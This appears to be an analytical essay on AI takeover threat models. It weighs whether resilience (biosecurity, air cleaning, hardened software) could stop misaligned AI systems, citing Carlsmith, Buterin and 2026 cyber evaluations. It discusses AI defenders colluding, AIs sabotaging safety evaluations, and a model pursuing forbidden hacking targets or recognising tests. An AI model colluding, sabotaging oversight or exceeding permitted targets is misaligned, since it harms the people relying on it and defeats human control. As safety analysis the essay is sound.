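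A short-term correlated advantage requires no agreement between the agents. Suppose war breaks out, and the AI systems running several countries' ports, banks and drones each use the confusion to seize resources. They could disempower humanity within days, even while fighting one another. Blocking their communications would not prevent this, so defenders would need enough spare capacity to deal with many rogue systems at once. Disaster requires all these agents to seek power within the same short period. That is unlikely if they choose independently, but one visible rebellion could set off others. The other agents might join in to share in a victory, or to act before people catch the first rebel and tighten controls.

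A long-term correlated advantage spreads the same process over a longer period. For example, one AI might escape and spread across servers in one country, and six months later an unrelated AI might do the same in another. Resilience helps most in this case, because people have time to notice each escape and recover from it. They lose control only if they repeatedly fail to do this before the next escape.

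An example with two agents shows the value of fast recovery. Suppose each goes rogue at a random moment during the same year, and people lose control if the second does so before they have dealt with the first. The chance of losing control is 75% if recovery takes six months and about 4% if it takes a week. A war or some other common trigger would remove much of this benefit, because the agents would tend to go rogue at about the same time.

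### When only other AI systems can restrain an AI

Buterin hopes that people could resist the leading AI with help from a second one that is nearly as capable. Carlsmith thinks a second AI like this could prevent either AI from gaining an advantage alone, but could let them gain one by coordinating.

Carlsmith expects that people will eventually need powerful AI agents to keep another one in check. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and resisting an army run by AI may take another such army. If people come to depend on these defenders, the defenders and the original agent will together hold far more power than people do, and could take over if they all joined forces. He considers this dependence more likely than a single AI gaining a unilateral advantage.

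Several things could weaken the argument. Some of the defensive work could go to AI systems that are not agents, such as a program that searches code for flaws but has no goals in the wider world. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that checking code for back doors, or judging whether a proposed action looks dangerous, doesn't seem to require a system that plans far ahead. People could also rely on technology whose workings they can verify for themselves. Finally, some domains may favour defence so strongly that a weaker system can hold off a stronger one. With encryption, for example, a cheap phone can protect a message from someone with vastly more computing power.

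Even if people do need AI defenders, those defenders may be unable to collude. They might have no private channel, or people might monitor everything they send to one another. Carlsmith regards preventing collusion as a promising and neglected defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but a difficult one against systems whose interactions people can't understand. He also notes that agents can sometimes coordinate without communicating, by correctly guessing what the others will do. His argument doesn't include the evidence about real AI systems' behaviour needed to tell whether they would collude.

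Agents with different goals would also have to divide what they won, which makes a takeover less attractive to each of them. Some might get a better deal by siding with people. Carlsmith therefore thinks that anyone predicting a coordinated takeover must explain why the agents would choose that alliance over other alliances.

### From one system's reliability to the chance of joint failure

If resilience removes every unilateral advantage, one misaligned system can no longer cause a disaster by itself. Alignment then has to be reliable enough that the systems don't all fail together, which may be much easier to achieve.

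Suppose five developers each run one highly capable system, each system independently has probability p of being misaligned and trying to take over, and society accepts a 1% total risk of takeover. If any one system could succeed alone, p can be at most about 0.2%. If a takeover needs all five, its probability is p⁵, so p can be as high as about 40%, roughly 200 times the earlier limit.

The gain shrinks quickly if the systems can fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a training method that all five developers use. The table's left column gives the share of each system's p that comes from a flaw affecting all five systems.

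| Share of p from a common flaw | Highest acceptable p if one system is enough | Highest acceptable p if all five must fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.33% | 2% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

If half of the risk comes from a common flaw, the fact that all five systems must fail raises the acceptable chance of failure for each system, p, only sixfold. If all of the risk comes from a common flaw, there is no gain, because the five systems are either all aligned or all misaligned. Making individual systems more reliable also helps less than the independent case suggests. If p is 10% and failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. Adding a 1% chance of a flaw that affects all five would make joint failure about a thousand times more likely.

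*The polarity problem*, an essay on whether one superintelligence or many would be safer, gives the hopeful version of this reasoning. It compares a single superintelligence that has a 10% chance of being aligned with a world of many superintelligences, 10% of which are aligned. Humanity has a better chance in the second world because it is sure to have some powerful allies. But a 10% chance of alignment for each system leads to the second world only if the systems turn out differently. If they all share the same fate, there is a 90% chance that humanity has no allies.

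The number of aligned systems people need also matters. With twenty independent systems, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, there is about an 88% chance that at least one is aligned, but only about a 13% chance that at least four are. The table optimistically assumes that one aligned system could protect humanity from the other four. If any three of the five could take over, the risk at a p of 10% would be 0.86%, compared with 0.001% if all five had to fail. The table also assumes that misaligned systems always manage to combine, which is pessimistic.

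Nobody has measured how much of the risk is common to different AI systems. Carlsmith expects copies of one model to be highly correlated in their alignment, so a million copies should count as roughly one system in these calculations. He thinks alignment is probably also somewhat correlated between successive generations of models, and between models from companies that use similar training methods. A company that used notably different methods would be more likely to have an aligned system when a competitor's was misaligned. If so, a defence using several AI systems gets much of its value from differences in how developers trained them.

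### Vulnerability as a matter of degree

In the February 2025 essay, Carlsmith replaced the single threshold with a broader idea, "global vulnerability". Humanity is in this condition when its hold on power depends on people successfully restricting what AI systems can do, on those systems choosing not to seek power, or both. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case. Vulnerability can also be local. For instance, an AI might be able to tamper with its own training but not escape or take over, so people could still correct it.

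The change matters because an AI that can take over easily is in a very different position from one that would probably fail. Carlsmith compares an AI's decision with that of an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million from her company and thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Even if she succeeds, she will have to lie, steal and spend her life on the run, and she may be fairly happy in her job, so wanting the money is not enough to make her take it.

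An AI that could take over by many easy routes would have little reason to fear failure. If it had a strong aversion to lying, it could probably find a route that didn't involve lying. An AI with only a few difficult routes might have to violate its scruples and also accept a large risk of failure. The deterrence Buterin hopes for therefore works partly by giving imperfect alignment more influence over the AI's decision. A system with some bad motives and some strong scruples might be safe in a well-defended world but dangerous in a fragile one.

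When society is less vulnerable, people also have some chance to learn from failed takeover attempts. If an AI attempts a takeover with a 5% chance of success, people will keep control 95% of the time and can then study what went wrong.

Carlsmith nevertheless expects the present course of AI development to lead to global vulnerability of some kind. His best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could break through today's best efforts to contain it. But he expects somewhat weaker AI systems to have spent time improving security and looking for weaknesses before the first superintelligence arrives. Competing developers may also have systems that are not far behind. How much these systems would help depends on the correlations just described.

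### Not knowing where the threshold lies

Resilience lets developers relax their standards only while a system is unable to take over, and they may not know when that changes. Carlsmith concedes in the 2024 essay that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. There may be no definite first try, only a series of AI systems, each more likely to succeed at taking over than the last.

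Overestimating society's defences could be very dangerous. Suppose society accepts a 1% risk from one system. If developers believe that an attempted takeover would have a 1% chance of success, they could release the system without any assurance about its alignment and think they were within the limit. If the true chance is 30%, the system's p should be no higher than about 3.3%, and releasing it without that assurance could create a risk of up to 30%, thirty times the limit.

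Carlsmith observes that anyone who relies on an AI being unable to do something is also making a critical try, but on a claim about the AI's abilities. The same applies to resilience. If a government permits a dangerous system because it believes air filters and secure networks would defeat an attack, it may get no chance to learn that it was wrong.

One reader of the 2024 essay thought the threshold might be the wrong thing to watch, because people could lose meaningful control before any AI or group of AIs gained a decisive advantage. As AI becomes more capable, competition may favour those who hand over decisions to it. A decisive advantage would then result from the loss of control and come too late to serve as a warning.

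Carlsmith's later essays offer a partial answer. *AI for AI safety* treats risk evaluation as a task in its own right and suggests using AI to help with it. AI systems could design and run tests, look for holes in a developer's safety argument, or forecast what the next model will be able to do. Forecasts have the advantage that people can later check them against what happened. If the evaluations are too uncertain, people can hold development back. This is sensible advice, but it requires AI evaluators that are not themselves hiding something, and Carlsmith lists sabotage by power-seeking systems among the main objections to his plan.

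Because vulnerability is a matter of degree, defences also remain useful if developers misjudge how close AI systems are to being able to take over. A system that needs the cooperation of ten others is less dangerous than one that needs no help, even if both are more capable than anyone realised. This is a reason to build defences, but it doesn't justify relaxing alignment standards, because developers who are unsure whether a system could take over have reason to set those standards as if it might already be able to.

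### Using the time that resilience buys

Carlsmith wants to use the period before takeover becomes possible to prepare for what comes after. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity, given the defences in place. Developers would try to stay in this sweet spot as long as possible while the AI systems helped with alignment research, security and coordination between governments.

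Resilience can extend this period. If better cybersecurity and faster vaccine development leave a more capable generation of AI unable to take over, researchers can safely get more help from it. They can use some of that help to build further defences, which might make the next generation safe to use too. Resilience would then give alignment researchers better tools and more time, even if the defences eventually failed.

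The period might be very short, however, or might not exist. An AI that is good enough to transform alignment research might already be good enough to take over. AI might also learn to speed up its own development well before it becomes useful for safety, in which case the period could last only a few weeks. A related plan is for developers to first build an expert AI researcher and have it solve alignment before they release more general systems. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) is sceptical of this plan, and expects no distinct moment when such an AI arrives and no clear gap in which to use it.

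Carlsmith's simple model puts capability on a single scale and compares one developer's systems with the level that developer can handle safely. A commenter on his essay raised the further difficulty that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within safe limits. A careful company would gain much less from a year in the sweet spot if a competitor went straight past it.

Carlsmith accepts that AI development may have to slow down. In 2025 he acknowledged that people are right to be suspicious of a plan to race to the brink of disaster and brake at the last second, because racing might make it harder to stop. He returned to the subject in 2026 in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic.

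Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely at least partly on their choosing not to. He doesn't rule out keeping even superintelligent systems from ever being able to do this, but he doubts that defences alone would be enough. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* lists several ways to harden the wider world, including stronger cybersecurity and biosecurity, resistance to manipulation, and better international responses to rogue AI. Unless these domains strongly favour defence, he expects hardening them against a superintelligence to require superhuman help. He considers the plan extremely risky if that help can come only from AI systems that people can't trust. He therefore sees restrictions on what AI can do as most promising for earlier systems, and thinks developers will probably need a mature science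 of shaping AI motives by the time they build full superintelligence.

Those motives would not have to be perfect. According to the summary of his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith thinks AI systems with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. But like Yudkowsky, he sees that developers can't safely test AI systems in the most dangerous of those situations. He called this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in August 2025. As an AI becomes more capable, developers have fewer safe situations in which to test it, unless defences improve at the same pace.

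If the first such AI behaves well, developers gain evidence that their methods work and a powerful assistant for aligning its successor. That could lower p for each later generation, although each generation with new opportunities to take over is another critical try.

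## Whether biological defences would close off an attack on humanity

Carlsmith and Buterin both expect better biosecurity to make it harder for an AI to take over. Engineered disease is central to takeover scenarios because a contagious pathogen copies itself and travels with the people it infects, so the attacker does not need factories, fuel and soldiers in every country. Disease also leaves intact the power stations and data centres that an AI needs. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, disease kills most of humanity and drones only have to find the survivors. If defences could reliably stop such an attack, a misaligned AI would have to use slower or more visible methods, and people would have a better chance of recovering.

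### How the defences work

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air. Filtration blows indoor air through a dense mat of fibres that traps the particles carrying viruses and bacteria. Engineers rate both in air changes per hour, the number of times an hour that a room receives its own volume of clean air. If a room gets one air change an hour through gaps and windows, and a filter adds three more, the concentration of infectious particles eventually falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, assuming the air mixes well. Cleaner air does little to protect someone who is coughed on at close range or who picks up a virus from a door handle.

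Germicidal ultraviolet light damages microbes so that they can no longer reproduce. Conventional lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers enclose them in fan units or point them at the air above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometres, and can shine on occupied rooms within set exposure limits. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, cite an experiment in which far-UVC light inactivated airborne bacteria as fast as 35 to 184 air changes an hour would remove them. Far-UVC lamps can produce ozone, which irritates the lungs.

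Respirators are close-fitting masks that filter the air the wearer breathes. They protect people outdoors or in untreated buildings, and could let engineers and nurses keep working during an epidemic. But people need to own them beforehand and know when to put them on. A respirator that blocks 90% of particles lowers its owner's exposure by only 45% if they wear it for half the time they are at risk.

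Defence against an infection without symptoms would depend on early detection. A PCR test looks for a genetic sequence that the laboratory already knows, so it can miss a new virus. Sequencing can read unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, air or saliva, and analysts can watch for unknown sequences that become more common from week to week. Suppose infections double every three days and analysts notice the virus once one person in a thousand has it. Nearly everyone would have it after about ten more doublings, leaving a month to respond. If cleaner air lengthened the doubling time to six days, there would be two months.

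### Whether the combined measures would stop an epidemic

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. An epidemic grows as long as each case causes more than one new case on average, so a disease with an R0 of 3 will die out only if people cut its transmission by more than two-thirds.

Buterin gets his estimate of a 10- to 20-fold cut in transmission by multiplying three rough figures. He credits better air quality with a fourfold reduction, telling infected people immediately that they should quarantine with a threefold reduction, and a modest boost to the airways' immune defences with a 1.5-fold reduction, for a total of 18-fold. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, and that larger cuts are possible.

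Researchers usually estimate the R0 of measles at 12 to 18. After a tenfold cut, each case would still cause 1.2 to 1.8 others, so measles could keep spreading among people without immunity. Buterin's claim is therefore true only near the top of his range.

Buterin's multiplication also assumes that cleaner air reaches every place where people infect one another. If only half of transmission happens in treated buildings, a fourfold cut there leaves 62.5% of total transmission, a 1.6-fold cut overall. The three measures together would then cut transmission about sevenfold. Even perfectly clean air in those buildings could at most halve transmission. To stop measles with an R0 of 12, about 83% of transmission would have to happen in treated buildings, assuming his other two figures are right.

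The gains from air filters and quarantine may also overlap. People who quarantine stay away from the offices and schools where the filters are, but may still infect their families. In the worst case, quarantine would prevent all the transmission in those buildings, so the filters would add nothing and the total cut would be 4.5-fold.

| Total cut in transmission | Cases caused by each case, R0 of 3 | R0 of 12 | R0 of 18 |
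|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 18-fold | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 7.2-fold (half of transmission in treated buildings) | 0.42 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 4.5-fold (filters add nothing to quarantine) | 0.67 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

Quarantine must prevent two thirds of transmission to cut it threefold. In Buterin's story of a pandemic in 2042, about 60% of people cooperate. Even if they all isolated themselves before infecting anyone, quarantine alone would cut transmission only 2.5-fold.

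Measles is a demanding test, however. Even the weakest combination in the table would stop a disease with an R0 of 3, which is roughly the usual estimate for the first strain of COVID-19. Reducing transmission can also slow an epidemic greatly without stopping it. If each case causes three others, one infection leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of transmission, compared with about 58 if each case causes 1.5.

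An AI could choose a pathogen with these defences in mind, and it could also infect many people directly. If each case causes 0.67 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person leads to about three cases in total before it dies out, so one that starts with a million people leads to about three million.

### Trials in care homes and schools

The best recent trials of cleaner air took place mostly in care homes, and they found much smaller effects than Buterin's fourfold cut. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned English care homes to receive portable filters or carry on as usual. The main analysis covered 1,158 residents in 91 homes over three winters. Residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter with filters and 1.04 without. After adjustment, the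 rate was 8% lower with filters, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36% lower to 33% higher. A useful benefit is possible, but a fourfold reduction from these machines is very unlikely.

In *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, a news report from the American infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, the air-quality scientists Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr blame the filters. They estimate that the filters supplied only one or two air changes an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five. Allen also suspects that the filters were often off, but this is less convincing, because staff reported that the typical resident's filter was in use on 97% of days.

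Hay and colleagues chose quiet settings for the filters because residents disliked noise and cold draughts. People would probably tolerate both in a deadly pandemic, so the trial may underestimate how much filters could help in an emergency. But Hay and colleagues suggest that most infections may have spread by touch or at close range, in which case larger filters would not have helped much. They did not measure air quality, so the trial cannot show which explanation is right.

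*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of ultraviolet light in four Australian care homes. The researchers fitted 179 devices in shared areas, but none in residents' bedrooms, and switched them on and off in alternating periods. They counted 227 infections with the light on and 248 with it off. The infection rate was 9% lower with the light on, a difference that chance could easily explain. An analysis they had not planned in advance found 12.2% fewer infections per week, but that is weaker evidence than the main result.

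The most striking result comes from a trial of far-UVC lamps, which is also the least reliable of these trials. Kristensen and colleagues compared ten Danish care homes without lamps with one that had them in its common rooms and another that had them in bedrooms too. They did not assign the homes at random. Hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in the first home with lamps but only 31% lower in the second, a result also compatible with no benefit. Because the home with more lamps did worse, something other than the light probably explains part of the difference. For example, the first home cleaned its common rooms daily and the second weekly. The count also included urinary tract infections, which people don't usually catch from the air, and at least one author was affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer.

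Evidence from schools is somewhat encouraging. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, a review, mentions a randomised trial in 95 Italian classrooms where air purifiers reduced pollution by 28% and absences by 11%. The trial had appeared only as a preprint, and children miss school for many reasons besides infection.

Far more studies of air cleaning measure its effect on the air than its effect on people. *Engineering Infection Controls to Reduce Indoor Transmission of Respiratory Infections* (2025) identified 672 studies, of which 57 included human participants. According to CIDRAP's *Many studies of air-cleaning tech say they curb viral spread*, six were randomised trials and none included an economic analysis. More trials are planned or under way. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024)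 describes a randomised trial of far-UVC in care homes, and *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes one of germicidal ultraviolet light in nursing homes.

Evidence on rapid testing is promising but covers only known diseases. HospiMedica's *Rapid Onsite Testing Reduces Emergency Department Transfers in Long-Term Care* describes a 2026 trial in 20 Toronto care homes, where trained staff used a desktop machine to test residents. It gave results in under an hour, compared with the usual three to five days from outside laboratories, which could let an infected resident isolate days earlier. But the machine tests only for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus, so it would not detect a new pathogen.

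The two randomised care-home trials suggest that cleaner air cuts infections by about 10%, though with wide uncertainty. If it reduced transmission by that much, Buterin's three measures together would cut transmission about fivefold, even if quarantine and immune boosting worked as well as he hopes. That could still stop a disease like early COVID-19, but not measles. Infection counts in care homes are only a rough guide to transmission across a whole society, and nobody has tested all three measures together.

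Cost should not be the main obstacle in rich countries. Hay and colleagues estimate that fifteen air filters would cost a care home about £10,275 over five years, including electricity and replacement parts. Equipping all of England's roughly 15,000 care homes would cost about £154 million. If reaching five air changes an hour required three times as many filters, the total would be about £460 million. Equipping offices, schools, trains and private homes would cost far more, and a government would have to install the filters before it knew whether an attack was coming.

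### RAND's study of human extinction

A RAND study examined whether AI could kill everyone, not how likely it was to try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. His team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

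They do not think nuclear weapons would be enough to kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but even if an AI launched them all, people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach everyone. The weapons also could not irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

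Vermeer's team worried more about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But his team concluded that a deliberate biological attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would mainly struggle to reach communities that cut themselves off once they learned of the danger. Early detection therefore matters even if it comes too late to stop the epidemic, because it gives those communities time to isolate themselves.

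Air filters and vaccines would not protect people from an attack through the climate. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles, but the team found that an AI able to hide the industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer writes that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after human society collapsed. The last requirement rules out systems that still depend on people to repair power stations and make chips. He considers extinction immensely difficult to cause but not impossible, and thinks somebody might accidentally create an AI with all four capabilities.

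These conclusions are more reassuring about extinction than about takeover, because an AI that wanted power would not need to kill everyone, or even try to.

### Attacks that nobody has prepared for

Biological defences would not stop an AI from attacking humanity in other ways, such as with greenhouse gases. In the 2025 exchange over *AI 2027*, critics of Buterin argued, as Yudkowsky does, that a superintelligent AI would find more such methods. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, abramdemski wrote that the AI's method would probably be better than any specific plan people could imagine. If so, people might not survive even if they could defeat the attack described in *AI 2027*.

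Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could stop any particular strategy, including a biological attack, if a friendly AI and the company behind it deployed countermeasures quickly enough. But he fears that defenders even six months behind the leading AI would lose, because that AI might think of a strategy they had missed or find a way to undermine their defences. They would be even worse off if the leading AI helped build those defences and sabotaged them.

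Another commenter, Viliam, argued that an AI would use several methods at once. It could release a virus, poison drinking water and send drones after anyone with protective equipment. If three defences each had an independent 90% chance of stopping the attack they were designed for, the chance that all three would succeed would be about 73%. Viliam also expected fewer than 1% of people to prepare for an attack, and thought an AI could make preparation look foolish.

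Buterin's best reply is that physical defences block whole classes of attack. A filter traps particles because of their size and movement, whatever genes they carry, and ultraviolet light can damage a virus that scientists have never seen. An AI that designed a thousand new airborne viruses would still have to get each of them past the same filters. Greater intelligence therefore helps an attacker less against these defences than against a vaccine made for one known virus.

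Each class of defence has limits. Air filters don't stop infections that spread through food, water or insect bites, and ordinary particle filters let gases through. Buterin argues that sequencing would catch even combinations of pathogens and chemicals that are harmless separately, like those in *AI 2027*. Sequencing could reveal the infection but not the chemical, because it reads genetic material. Health officials would also have to treat an apparently harmless infection as an emergency.

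Buterin concedes that his biological arguments do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Filters could still trap airborne mirror microbes, but human immune systems might not recognise them, and the organisms might also spread through soil and water. Stopping small drones would require barriers, detectors or other drones. Buterin thinks neither threat could produce a sudden and complete victory, and that it is easier to see how people could defend themselves with comparable means. He does not describe those defences in detail.

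Biological defences would stop some attacks but might not stop all of them. They would help most against an AI that can design a pathogen but has few other ways to hurt people, and much less against one that also has factories, drones and the trust of governments.

### How far biological defence lowers the chance of an irrecoverable failure

Suppose that without biological defences, q, the chance that a system's alignment failure would be irrecoverable, is 1, and that the AI would attack with disease in 60% of cases. Defences that stopped three quarters of those attacks would lower q to 0.55 if the AI tried nothing else. The system's permitted chance of alignment failure could then rise 1.8-fold under the same limit on total risk. If the AI found another successful method half of the time that disease failed, q would be about 0.78 and the permitted chance would rise only 1.3-fold. If it always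 found one, q would stay at 1.

For a less capable system that would rely on disease in 95% of cases and had no alternative, the same defences would lower q to about 0.29, so the permitted chance of failure could rise about 3.5-fold. This is why biological defence is likely to matter most before AI systems control much industry or military power, though the numbers are only illustrative. Biological defence would also help against natural pandemics and human attackers, so governments have reason to build it even if they expect it to fail against a superintelligence.

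People with clean air and good vaccines might also survive an attack without regaining control. Kokotajlo expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and agrees that countermeasures could prevent a single strike from winning it. But he points out that a country such as France would still have to defeat armies of robots and drones built in the United States and China. To lower q for a system that powerful, people would also have to keep it out of the computers, factories and weapons through which it could govern.

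## Whether hardened software and infrastructure would withstand AI attackers

A rogue AI system needs computers to run on, and it would reach most factories, banks and weapons through computers that belong to other people. It could break into those computers through software flaws, which AI systems have become very good at finding. Defenders can use similar systems to find the flaws first, but attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

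### Buterin's case for the defender

Many security professionals doubt that software can be truly secure. They would repair flaws as they are found and deter attackers by keeping a stock of flaws to exploit in retaliation. Buterin thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage. He accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superhuman tool for finding flaws would at first find many to exploit. But he argues that once developers have similar tools, they can check each version of a program before releasing it, and an attacker who later searches the same code should find nothing new.

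Buterin also points to a trend in the number of bugs per thousand lines of code. This evidence is weak because he got the figures from an AI research tool, and they assume top-quality security methods that much of the world's software never receives.

Buterin expects two kinds of software flaw to survive. Some arise because people find it hard to say exactly what they want a program to do. Others will remain in software where security matters little, because developers will prefer to add features. He thinks neither kind will survive in the systems that keep people alive.

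*AI 2027* assumes 100 million superintelligent copies that think 2,400 times faster than people. He also argues that if these copies could not produce secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a good argument that secure code is possible, but the code would protect hospitals and power companies only if they were running it when the attack came.

Critics of this optimism point to old systems, slow repairs and human error. A hospital scanner may run software that its maker no longer supports, and a water company may be unable to update a controller without stopping its pumps. Even perfect code won't stop a caller from tricking an employee into giving up a password. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic shares Buterin's hope that developers will catch flaws before release, but warns of a dangerous period in which AI finds flaws faster than people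 repair them.

### Proof, isolation and repair

Formal verification is the most thorough way to rule out flaws. Developers write an exact specification of what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years. The core of Linux has more than 30 million lines, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026).

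AI could make these proofs much easier to produce. People wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a small, well-tested program can check a finished proof. But people would still have to get the specification right, and a proof about software usually assumes that the chips work as designed. Buterin therefore wants manufacturers to make critical hardware in ways that others can verify.

Sandboxing limits the damage from flaws that remain. It confines a program to a small part of the computer, so an attacker who takes over the program must find a second flaw to get out. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that Astra, an OpenAI model it tested, found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code and used it to run code of its own. The testers had switched off the browser's sandbox. With the sandbox on, Astra would have needed another flaw to take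 over the browser completely.

To repair a flaw, someone must confirm it and report it to the software's maintainers, who write and release a correction, or patch. Users must then install it. Researchers usually keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever is sooner.

A patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. OpenAI has tested how well AI can do this with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models receive the patches for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and try to turn the flaws into attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got a perfect score, although OpenAI suspects that it remembered some of the flaws from training. A company that waits a month to install a patch may therefore be in more danger during that month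 than before the patch came out.

### What AI attackers could do in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

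In April, Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial site. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office section, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to AISI's May post, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). OpenAI later reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol finished The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

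The cyber capabilities of leading models have grown faster than AISI predicted. In November 2025, AISI estimated that they doubled every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

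The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no staff looking for intruders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active monitoring and rapid response to future tests.

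OpenAI's tests of Astra used real software. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

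For its main test, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it run up to 64 helper agents. Experts watched for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a hardened operating system.

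Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, got more mixed results. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Astra solved none of the seven hardest and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. The two companies' results may disagree because the targets, the time allowed or the definition of "hardened" differed. Neither company names most of the products. Both sets of tests still indicate that good defences made attacks slower or less likely to succeed.

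These tests measure what a model can do when asked, which bears on q, the chance that an alignment failure would be irrecoverable. They don't measure p, the chance of an alignment failure, which might fall as capability rises. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks alongside tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of tests run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI cautions that passing every test doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

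### How quickly defenders repaired what AI found

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to the Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model.

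Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals, which make the results easier to follow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
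| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch roughly tripled. Maintainers produced about three patches a day over this period. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if nobody reported another flaw. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates from some of the later totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). It may also have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

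Many of the reported flaws may be less dangerous than they sound. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the model's findings and confirmed 94% as real, but that 94% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside review.

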